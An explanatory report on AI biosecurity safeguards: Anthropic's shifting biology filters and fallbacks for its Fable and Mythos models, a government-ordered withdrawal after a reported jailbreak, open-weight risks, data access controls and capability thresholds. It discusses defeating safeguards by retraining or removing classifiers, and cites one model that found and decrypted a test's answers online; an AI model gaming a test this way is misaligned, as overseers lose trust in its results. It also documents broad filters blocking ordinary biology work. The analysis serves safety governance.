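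Even a prompt repair can become outdated. The AI tools that Horvitz and Wittmann used to redesign proteins were two years old when *Science* published the study, and newer ones are more capable. Diggans would like researchers to repeat the exercise with current tools every six months to check whether the updated software still works.

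## A worked case, the biology safeguards of Claude Fable 5

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic repeatedly changed how Claude Fable 5 and its successors handled biology, and publicly explained most of the changes. The table shows how the changes affected people with biology questions.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What usually answered a biology question |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model |
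| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 after a government order | Opus 4.8, if the user chose it |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Opus 4.8 |
| By 7 August | Opus 5 becomes the fallback for biology | Opus 5 |
| 6 August | Anthropic narrows the biology classifier | Fable 5 for everyday questions, Opus 5 for research |
| September | Fable 5.1 and a programme for vetted life scientists | The same for the public, Mythos 5.1 for vetted scientists |
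| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The same division, with newer models |

### A broad filter at launch

Anthropic's classifiers had long blocked a narrow range of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, the company widened them to cover most requests about biology or chemistry. The company said it did so because it was concerned that well-resourced groups were seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at practical scientific tasks.

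The evidence for the second reason came from gene therapy. Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy. Dyno Therapeutics had developed the variants but had not published them, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Anthropic's newest models, which had not been trained for the task, did better than models built specifically for proteins. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is an early warning but doesn't prove that the model could design a dangerous virus.

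The launch announcement contains less evidence for the first reason. In May, a classifier had blocked the grant application that led to the first of the five cases Anthropic published in September. That investigation may have contributed to the company's concern, but Anthropic did not mention it at launch.

Anthropic released Fable 5 before it had a more precise filter so that people in other fields could use the model in the meantime. It later estimated that waiting for the filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected to divert fewer harmless requests over time.

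This order makes sense because Anthropic can correct an overly broad rule a month later but cannot take back help with a weapon. But the company also had a commercial reason not to wait, and biologists bore most of the burden of its decision. An access programme ready on launch day would have reduced that burden. Anthropic said in June that some biomedical researchers could join one in the coming weeks. By 27 August, eleven weeks later, it had enrolled only its first participants.

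### What scientists complained of

The filter burdened biologists more than Anthropic's launch figures suggested. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but that figure is an average over all users.

The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) described the safeguards on 14 June as prohibiting any question about biology or cybersecurity. It gave one example from its author and another from the scientist Stephen D. Turner. "Any question" was a slight exaggeration, since Anthropic later said it had blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

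The same newsletter praised what the model could do without the filter, reporting that general biologists working with Mythos had matched specialists and had finished in 16 hours an analysis that would otherwise have taken an estimated 72.5 working days. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's own scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. An answer from Opus could therefore be noticeably worse than the one Fable would have given.

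The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports that the blocking became a running joke. One observer joked that Fable 5 would not explain where babies come from. Users also complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

Some of these interruptions follow from the design that Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A scientist who uploads a paper on toxins and asks for help with its statistics could therefore set off the classifiers. After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus unless the user returns to Fable, but the original request is still in the conversation and may cause another switch.

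*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, at launch, a flagged prompt sent to Fable 5 through the API produced a refusal unless the user had set up a fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the fallback was automatic, but the software recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer. A researcher who did not check that log could credit Fable with work that Opus had done. IntuitionLabs (2026) advises scientists to record the exact model and every fallback, and to repeat any analysis with important consequences.

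Anthropic also charges for biology requests that its classifier blocks before Fable starts to answer. This makes probing the filter with thousands of prompts more expensive for attackers, but scientists pay the same charge when it blocks a harmless question by mistake. Anthropic justifies the policy partly by saying that, as of September, biology had one of the lowest false positive rates of any category.

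### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and the company's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

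The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their finding concerned software vulnerabilities, not biology. This explanation comes mainly from Anthropic, whose *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow, and that withdrawing models over such findings would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new ones. The company had an obvious interest in making this argument, but its later tests support the claim that the bypass was narrow. All eight of the other models it tested could produce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability.

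The withdrawal changed little for people with biology questions, because Fable 5 had already been passing most of those questions to Opus 4.8, which remained available throughout.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 probably came back first in part because Anthropic knew which organisations used it. A government can more easily make an exception for known organisations than for an anonymous public.

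It is less clear why the government lifted the controls. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* notes that Anthropic had added safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader explanation, describing two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had also offered the government more early access to future models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks.

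The technical repair was a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic announced no change to the biology classifier at that point.

The dispute led Anthropic to propose a common way of judging how serious a jailbreak is, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could find the technique. Its examples all concern cyberattacks. The third score would need particular care in biology, where a person who gets an answer on the first try may still face months of laboratory work. Counting only the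 effort spent on prompting would overstate how immediate the danger is.

### A new fallback and new rules

By early August, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. This affected the quality of the answers to blocked questions, but not which questions the filter blocked. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that Anthropic does not send biology questions from people who use Opus 5 directly to another model, because it considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology than Fable 5.

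On some scientific work, the new fallback gave users little reason to complain. Anthropic tested both models on Terminal-Bench-Science, which measures how well AI agents do scientific work. Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5, with its safeguards on, scored 24.7%, a difference within the margin of error. The test covers more than biology, so it does not show that the two models are equally good at tasks such as designing a protein.

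The change to the filter took effect on 6 August, according to Anthropic's help page, and the company's announcement is dated 7 August. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from internal and external experts. They then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

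Users could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology coursework much more often, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to illustrate the difficulty. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist looking for a similar drug would still have had to work with Opus 5.

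The broad filter probably made the narrower one easier to write, because each student's homework question that it sent to Opus gave Anthropic an example of where the rule was too broad. At launch, the company said that keeping conversations for 30 days would help it find such mistakes, and its help page asks users to report them. Anthropic does not say how much of the August revision came from these records and reports, and how much came from the experts.

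### What the 85% figure measures

In Anthropic's tests, the August revision reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. In September, Anthropic described the result as an 85% reduction in how often the safeguards fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions are equivalent only if nearly all the fallbacks in the test came from such requests.

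Suppose the original filter diverted 1,000 biology requests, 800 of them everyday questions and 200 of them research questions that the new filter still diverts. If diversions of everyday questions fall by 85%, to 120, the total falls to 320, a 68% reduction. An 85% reduction in the total would leave 150 diversions, fewer than the 200 research questions alone. The September description is narrower and probably safer to use. Someone who works in a virology laboratory should not expect 85% fewer interruptions.

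Neither version measures whether more harmful requests get through. If 10 of 10,000 diverted requests are harmful and the new filter diverts only 1,500, fallbacks drop by about 85% whether the filter still catches all 10 or misses five.

A narrower filter could plausibly miss more harmful requests. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and every new exception for teaching or medicine gives them another harmless purpose to imitate. Better training examples could offset this by making the classifier more accurate on both harmful and harmless requests. The company's assurance that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content is relevant evidence, but it includes no figure.

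To settle the question, Anthropic would need to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, then let attackers adapt to each. It could publish the two miss rates without revealing any of the requests. The BioTIER retest in July compared both kinds of error over time for four models, but not for Fable 5.

### Research moves to a separate programme

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was more capable in biology than Mythos 5, but not enough to reach the company's next risk level, so it kept the same safeguards. The public version continued to send life science research questions to Opus models.

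By contrast, Anthropic relaxed the public model's cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5.1 could look for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them, and users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interruptions. In biology, Anthropic instead directed professionals to its Life Sciences Verification Program. Treating the two fields differently is reasonable if harmless work is easier to separate from harmful work in software than in virology.

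When Anthropic first described the programme in June, it planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By September, it was offering them Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. Vetted scientists still face some limits on biology, which is sensible because vetting does little against an insider. Anthropic has not said whether this is why it changed the plan.

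At first, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic had expanded both of its verification programmes by 9 November, when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 kept strong biology safeguards, and Anthropic still does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology or drug development.

The drop in performance from a fallback has probably grown. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, but Anthropic's help page still lists Opus 5, which scored 29.0%, as the fallback for biology. A biologist without access to Mythos may do better to start with the newer Opus 5.5, which scored 58.7% on the same test with its own safeguards on.

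Anthropic may have a safety reason for not using Opus 5.5 as the fallback. On Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, above Mythos 5.1's 79.1%. A fallback protects against misuse only if it is clearly less capable in the restricted area. As its cheaper models improve, Anthropic will have to keep an old model as the fallback, put stronger filters on the new one, or refuse more requests outright.

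### What prompted a quick response

The June order had the fastest effect. Anthropic withdrew the model the same day and had a new cybersecurity classifier in place within three weeks. Biologists waited just over eight weeks for the August revision, although their problem was known from the start. Their revision took longer partly because blocking one reported technique is easier than rewriting the rules for all of biology. The government could also force Anthropic to act, while biologists could only send feedback or use another company's model.

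In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It has not said whether the staff moves or the work to get Fable 5 back online delayed the biology revision.

The public record documents complaints about excessive blocking much better than misuse that got through. Anthropic's launch announcement describes extensive attacks on the cybersecurity classifiers, but for biology it reports only what the model could do and omits how well the classifiers withstood attack. The company says its five misuse cases led it to revise its safeguards, but it doesn't specify which rules changed or whether any applied to Fable. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the August revision also closed gaps that those investigations had found.

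## Models that can be downloaded and altered

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in a day, and later rewrite its biology filter, because the model ran only on computers that the company and its partners controlled. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control and can no longer see how people use the model, revoke access for a user who turns out to be dangerous, or fix copies that other people hold.

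This applies to general language models as well as design models. Further training can remove a language model's refusals, and someone running their own copy can leave out the safety classifier. As published, Reflection's open-weight Beam model refused 64.6% of the restricted BioTIER prompts, but an altered copy could refuse far fewer. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) warns that, without better safeguards, open-weight models may keep spreading the dual-use abilities of the leading models a few months after those models appear.

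A safeguard that nobody can repair also has to last much longer. Suppose that in any month there is a 5% chance that somebody finds a way to defeat it. A host that repairs each fault within a month has a broken safeguard about 5% of the time. With published weights, the chance that somebody has defeated the safeguard after *m* months is:

P = 1 − 0.95ᵐ

That is 46% after one year and 71% after two. Publishing a corrected version doesn't help much, because anyone who wants the faulty one can keep it.

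### How many tools are already open

In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index, the source of Carter and Butchello's misuse scenarios. Its researchers found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. According to Chan and colleagues, developers released almost as many of these tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

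RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* assessed 57 of the most advanced tools in detail. It rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that they should be followed up case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. A Red rating is a judgement about what a tool could contribute to misuse, and doesn't mean that anyone has misused it.

Of the 13 tools rated potentially dangerous, eight (61.5%) were fully open, which usually means that anyone can get the code, the training data and the weights. With so few tools, reclassifying one would change the percentage by almost eight points. The figure excludes the other 1,050 tools, which the researchers did not assess in the same detail.

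The scoring may have affected the result too. The method outlined in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) included assessing a tool's maturity and availability before calculating a composite score. If availability raised the score, open tools were more likely to end up in the Red group.

The researchers found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how easily people could get it, so developers of the riskier tools were apparently no more cautious about releasing them. Chan and colleagues suspect that many never made a deliberate decision and followed the custom of their field. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on that year's International AI Safety Report, cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

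RAND is now building a continuously updated successor to the index. It plans to include a calculator that would estimate a model's risk and suggest safeguards, based on the model's characteristics and the developer's release plans. RAND stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate. Such a tool would be most useful to a university laboratory that has no biosecurity specialist and is deciding whether to make a model downloadable, which can't be undone.

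### Leaving data out of training

Developers who intend to publish a model's weights have to build any protection into the model itself. They want this protection to be "tamper-resistant", meaning that removing it should take a lot of effort.

The DNA model Evo 2 is the main example of excluding training data as a safeguard. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. They hoped that a model trained without these genomes would be of little use for designing them. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses that infect humans. The developers of the protein model ESM3 left out viral proteins, which had a similar effect on its performance in virology.

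Tests of this protection's durability have been less encouraging. Red-teamers found that ESM3 could still produce some of what its developers had tried to exclude. Retraining restored only a modest part of Evo 2's missing ability, so excluding data still provided some protection. Exclusion is probably more useful against people who use a downloaded model unaltered than against a team that already knows how to train one.

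Excluding data from training also hurts honest users. Evo 2 gives poor predictions to a laboratory that wants to know which mutations might help a circulating virus escape a vaccine, for the same reason that it gives poor predictions to an attacker. Anthropic can offer Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted scientists from the same underlying model, but a developer who leaves the data out would have to train another model to offer virologists a fuller version.

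Developers also have to guess which data to exclude. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no guidance from experts on which data pose meaningful risks. Some will leave out too much and others too little.

### Removing knowledge and resisting retraining

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it performs badly on a chosen subject but keeps its other abilities. This is attractive if a hazard is discovered only after training, when starting again would cost too much. In tests, unlearning has lowered language models' scores on questions about hazardous subjects with little loss of general ability. However, studies of models' internal activity have found hazardous information still present after unlearning appeared to succeed.

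It may be enough for a hosted model to stop giving the answer, but if strangers will retrain a model, its developer needs to know whether the information is gone or only hidden. Chan and colleagues think that tools for examining a model's internal activity could help auditors tell the difference, though auditors cannot use them to certify that an ability is absent.

Weight locking is meant to make retraining less effective. The developer changes the weights in a way that preserves the model's initial behaviour but makes its restricted abilities harder to restore. In tests on genomic models, locking weakened the standard retraining methods, but attackers who understood the defence recovered some of the abilities. The Chan review recommends locking only as a supplement to other safeguards, and this caution is more credible because all three of its authors helped to develop the method. A lock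 might also hinder scientists who want to adapt a model to their own harmless data, which is one of the main reasons to download it.

The timing of red-teaming matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because developers have to find and fix weaknesses before release. If red-teamers discover after release that retraining restores a dangerous ability, the developer can do little except warn people. Red-teamers therefore need to be allowed to alter the model before release, as well as query it.

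### Controlling the data at the source

Excluding data from training works only as long as other people can't add the data later. Pannu points out that if one developer leaves out viral data that remain online, third parties can retrain the finished model on those data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose restricting the most sensitive data before they reach any developer. Pannu co-wrote the paper, and a version of the proposal appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

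The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name recalls the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use them | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with managed access | Logs and download limits |
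| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with an accredited identity | Hardware keys and watermarks |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause illness or resist immunity | Users with approval for a particular purpose | Work inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms | Users who pass screening in advance | The same, with stricter identity checks |

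At levels 3 and 4, researchers would send their programs to the data instead of downloading the data. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through England's OpenSAFELY, but not to train large AI models. A secure environment would also have to prevent users from taking away the weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data, so they could not publish such a model in full.

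Bloomfield and colleagues reason that computing power and programming skill are now widely available, but good biological data remain expensive and take expertise to produce. Restricting data could therefore be more effective than restricting code. They add that tight control of a small amount of data could let developers publish models with less worry, because nobody could easily get the data needed to restore a dangerous ability.

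This depends on whether models need the restricted data. The higher levels mostly cover measurements of what a virus does, on the assumption that a model can't work this out from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses function, and that the levels would need revision if this approach keeps improving. The rules would also apply only to new data. Sequences and measurements that are already public would stay public, so any protection would come gradually, as new data became more valuable than old.

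There is also disagreement about how strong a barrier needs to be. Pannu argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* that even minor obstacles would make a difference against lone actors and small groups, because anyone can now download the data anonymously. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, supports the proposal but doubts that minor obstacles will work. He cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't solve a test question, so it found the encrypted answers online and worked out how to decrypt them. A registration form would at least record who asked for the data, but it wouldn't stop an agent that had found another copy.

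Support for the idea is wide but less specific than some reports suggest. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues say the researchers endorsed data controls in general, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. A RAND report in August 2026 also recommended protecting biological tools and datasets that contribute to medical advances, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

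### What data controls would cost science

Labenz estimates that about 1% of biological data would face extra restrictions. The estimate covers data linking pathogens' sequences to dangerous properties, which fits levels 2 to 4. Level 1 would also cover ordinary sequences of many viruses, so the true share could be larger. Whatever the share, the restrictions would mainly affect virologists, because most of the data they use may be restricted. Nobody has measured how much research they would lose.

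Delay is likely to be a major drawback of restricting access to data. The US National Institutes of Health already uses committees to decide who may see human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues note that these committees can take months and that some scientists find their decisions arbitrary. They want guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and clear written rules, so that researchers don't have to debate what applies to them. They also want public money for a shared secure computing environment, since few small laboratories could pay for one powerful enough to train AI.

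An outbreak would be the system's hardest test. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that many early studies of the new coronavirus would probably have fallen into level 3 or 4, including work on how its mutations affected antibodies. Researchers shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant this one would be, so an expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift them before there was enough evidence.

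An exception for the outbreak virus might also be too narrow. Pannu explains that vaccine designers knew which protein to target from years of research on the first SARS virus, which had stopped spreading long before. Under the proposed levels, some of that older research could have been restricted when the new virus appeared. Scientists who already had approval could still have used it, but newcomers to the field would have had to apply during the emergency. A rule could instead automatically open data on a new virus and its close relatives for a few months unless a panel objected. This would work better in an emergency than requiring the panel to meet first, but it would also release some of the most sensitive data to everyone.

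### The case for open release

Scientists have good reasons to want models they can download. A published result is easier to trust if someone else can reproduce it, and doing so years later may require the exact version of the model. A host can change or retire a model at any time. The US government's order of June 2026 made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for almost three weeks, but nobody could have cut off access to a model already on thousands of computers.

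Outsiders also need the weights to check a developer's claims about safety. Because researchers were free to retrain Evo 2, they could show that its data exclusion was reversible. If its developers had kept the model on their own servers, the public might still believe that leaving out the data was enough. Much of the research on what biological models learn internally also requires examining the models directly.

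A laboratory with little money can download a free model and adapt it to a local disease without paying for a subscription or applying to a reviewer who may not have heard of the institution. The model also works with a poor internet connection, and a hospital can use it to analyse confidential samples without sending them to a company abroad.

Open models also help defenders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein language models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Chan and colleagues argue that indiscriminate restrictions would sacrifice defensive and medical benefits that are themselves a form of biosecurity. They also leave open whether a published model gives an attacker much more than published sequences and search tools already do. If it adds little, restricting it would give up these benefits for almost no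 protection.

This argument is very strong for most biological tools, since even among the 57 advanced tools in the Global Risk Index, about half needed no immediate action. It is weaker for a model with a dangerous ability that people can't get elsewhere. Defenders benefit from such a model too, but they can apply for access, and a few weeks' delay usually harms them less than an irreversible release could harm everyone.

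### Where hosted access falls short

Hosting can meet many of the needs that supporters of openness describe. Peer reviewers can run a hosted model to check a result, and hosting suits the laboratories without powerful computers that Carter and Butchello have in mind. A host could also promise to keep old versions running for a fixed period, and could let independent testers work with the weights on its premises.

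These arrangements depend on the host's continuing goodwill and money. A small laboratory can publish a model by uploading it once, but a host has to keep paying for as long as anyone relies on the model. Inviting testers also lets the host choose them, whereas Evo 2's critics did not need an invitation to test it.

Academic promotion is another obstacle. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), whose author serves on university promotion committees, says it took years to persuade such committees to give credit for open-source software. Most would not yet recognise a model released under managed access as a comparable contribution. A young researcher who hosts a risky model responsibly could therefore do more work than one who publishes the weights, yet get less credit. Funders can pay for the computers, but universities would also have to change their promotion criteria.

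It is sensible to host a model that might be dangerous before publishing its weights. The developer can watch how people use it, let red-teamers try to retrain it, and release the weights later if the results are reassuring. A developer who publishes the weights first can't restrict access to them afterward. For the eight high-concern tools that were already fully open in 2025, it is too late to host first, so any protection has to come from checks later in the process, such as synthesis screening.

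## Company commitments, law and outside checks

A company that hosts its own model can update the safeguards at any time, but updates cost money, delay releases and irritate customers. Until recently, companies updated safeguards mainly because they had promised to. Laws in the European Union and California now back some of those promises, and a few outsiders have begun to check whether companies keep them.

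### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has promised stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets its thresholds in a voluntary policy, currently *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI uses the same levels in both its *Preparedness Framework* and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws. Both companies distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones.

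| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "CB-1": the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | "CB-2": the model could take the place of the rare experts needed to develop a new one |
| OpenAI | "High": the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | "Critical": the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a threat from start to finish without human intervention |

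OpenAI compares each model with a fixed 2021 baseline, so a series of small increases can't go unnoticed, as it might if the company compared each model with the one before. But this comparison is a poor measure of how much a new model adds in 2026, when people can download capable models for free.

OpenAI considers test scores, red-teaming and expert advice together when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so no single test settles the question. It has treated some models as having crossed because it couldn't rule out that they had. This precaution is sensible when a proper uplift trial takes months.

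If a model crosses the lower threshold, OpenAI commits to holding it back until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If it crosses the higher threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic's response to the lower threshold for an earlier Mythos model included real-time classifiers, controls on who could be exempt from them, a bounty programme and protection against theft of the weights.

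At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its revenue, make the final decision and can reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees their decisions. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

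### Judgements near the upper threshold

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that the stronger Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the second judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic had already expressed some uncertainty about the previous version in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

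Anthropic had also changed the threshold itself. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned a model helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model can help a team of experts without being able to replace an expert.

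The change took effect on 26 May, two weeks before the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and outsiders can't tell whether the model would have crossed the old threshold. There may be a good technical reason for the new wording, but a threshold is a weak constraint on a company that can redefine it shortly before a release.

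Thresholds also leave long stretches in which developers don't have to change their safeguards, as when Anthropic kept the same ones for the more capable Mythos 5.1. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers specify how they will strengthen safeguards as uplift grows between thresholds.

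Competition can weaken these promises further. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk does not increase. This is understandable, since one company's restraint achieves less when the same help is available elsewhere, but it also means the least careful developer can influence how careful the others are. When Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026, Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that people had relied on.

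### Reviews before wider release

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a more gradual system. A new model starts in an isolated research environment, then goes to employees for ordinary work, and finally to outside users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI says it has held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

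The review before employees get the model matters for biology because an employee could misuse it too. OpenAI uses the same biological classifiers on the internal and public versions, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). After public release, AI agents and human reviewers search across accounts for people trying to misuse the model.

OpenAI wants to base such decisions on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as in those industries. Its first guidelines cover model training and misbehaviour, so they are not a ready-made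 safety case for biology.

A biological safety case might start from the claim that a novice with an ordinary account can't get enough help to make a known pathogen. The developer would support this with uplift studies, measurements of how long red-teamers took to break the safeguards, and evidence on how quickly it bans suspicious accounts. It would also list its assumptions, for example that an expert needs at least 70 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If a tester finds one in seven hours, the argument no longer holds, and the developer must repair the safeguard or restrict the model.

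OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. When it accepts the remaining risk from a model, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them. This record would do more to keep safeguards current than a launch-day test score, but only if someone regularly checks whether those conditions have occurred.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act makes some of these safeguards compulsory. Providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" must test them, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

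The EU AI Act states developers' duties in general terms. For the details, developers can follow a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories agree to assess biological risk along with chemical, radiological and nuclear risk, and to keep assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life. Following the code does not prove that a company has obeyed the law, and a company that does not sign must still show the European Commission another way of meeting its duties.

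OpenAI, for example, applies the code through a framework under which it writes a report on the risks and safeguards of each covered model. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. It also considers every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It can decide against an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

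The first of these exceptions does not account for the safeguards. A model's abilities can stay the same while attackers share a new way to bypass its filters. The general duty to update would still apply if OpenAI recognised how serious the attack was, but the routine six-month check could miss the attack.

### GovAI's criticisms

In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* criticised these rules for leaving developers too much discretion. One problem is that companies use different tests, baselines and reporting formats, so the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, can't easily compare their results. The two conflicting BioTIER results for GPT-OSS-120B are an example.

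GovAI also found that evaluations focus on the standard public release and cover trusted access versions less consistently. This is a serious gap because results for the public version don't apply to versions with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI has done some of this testing. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published eleven days after GovAI's report, covers eight tests of biological and chemical ability, as well as the safeguards for that restricted model. But OpenAI chose the tests and the format, so GovAI's complaint about comparability still applies.

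The third criticism is that regulators have little information about how companies monitor biological risks, who hears about a worrying finding and what the company then does. Even Anthropic's unusually detailed account of its five misuse cases left much of this out.

GovAI makes nine recommendations, five of which it treats as priorities. In those five, it says developers should evaluate trusted access versions for biological risk and set up procedures for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological incidents after release. They should also report how well their safeguards work and withstand attack, name in advance the response that each capability threshold will trigger, and report biological uplift in a standard format.

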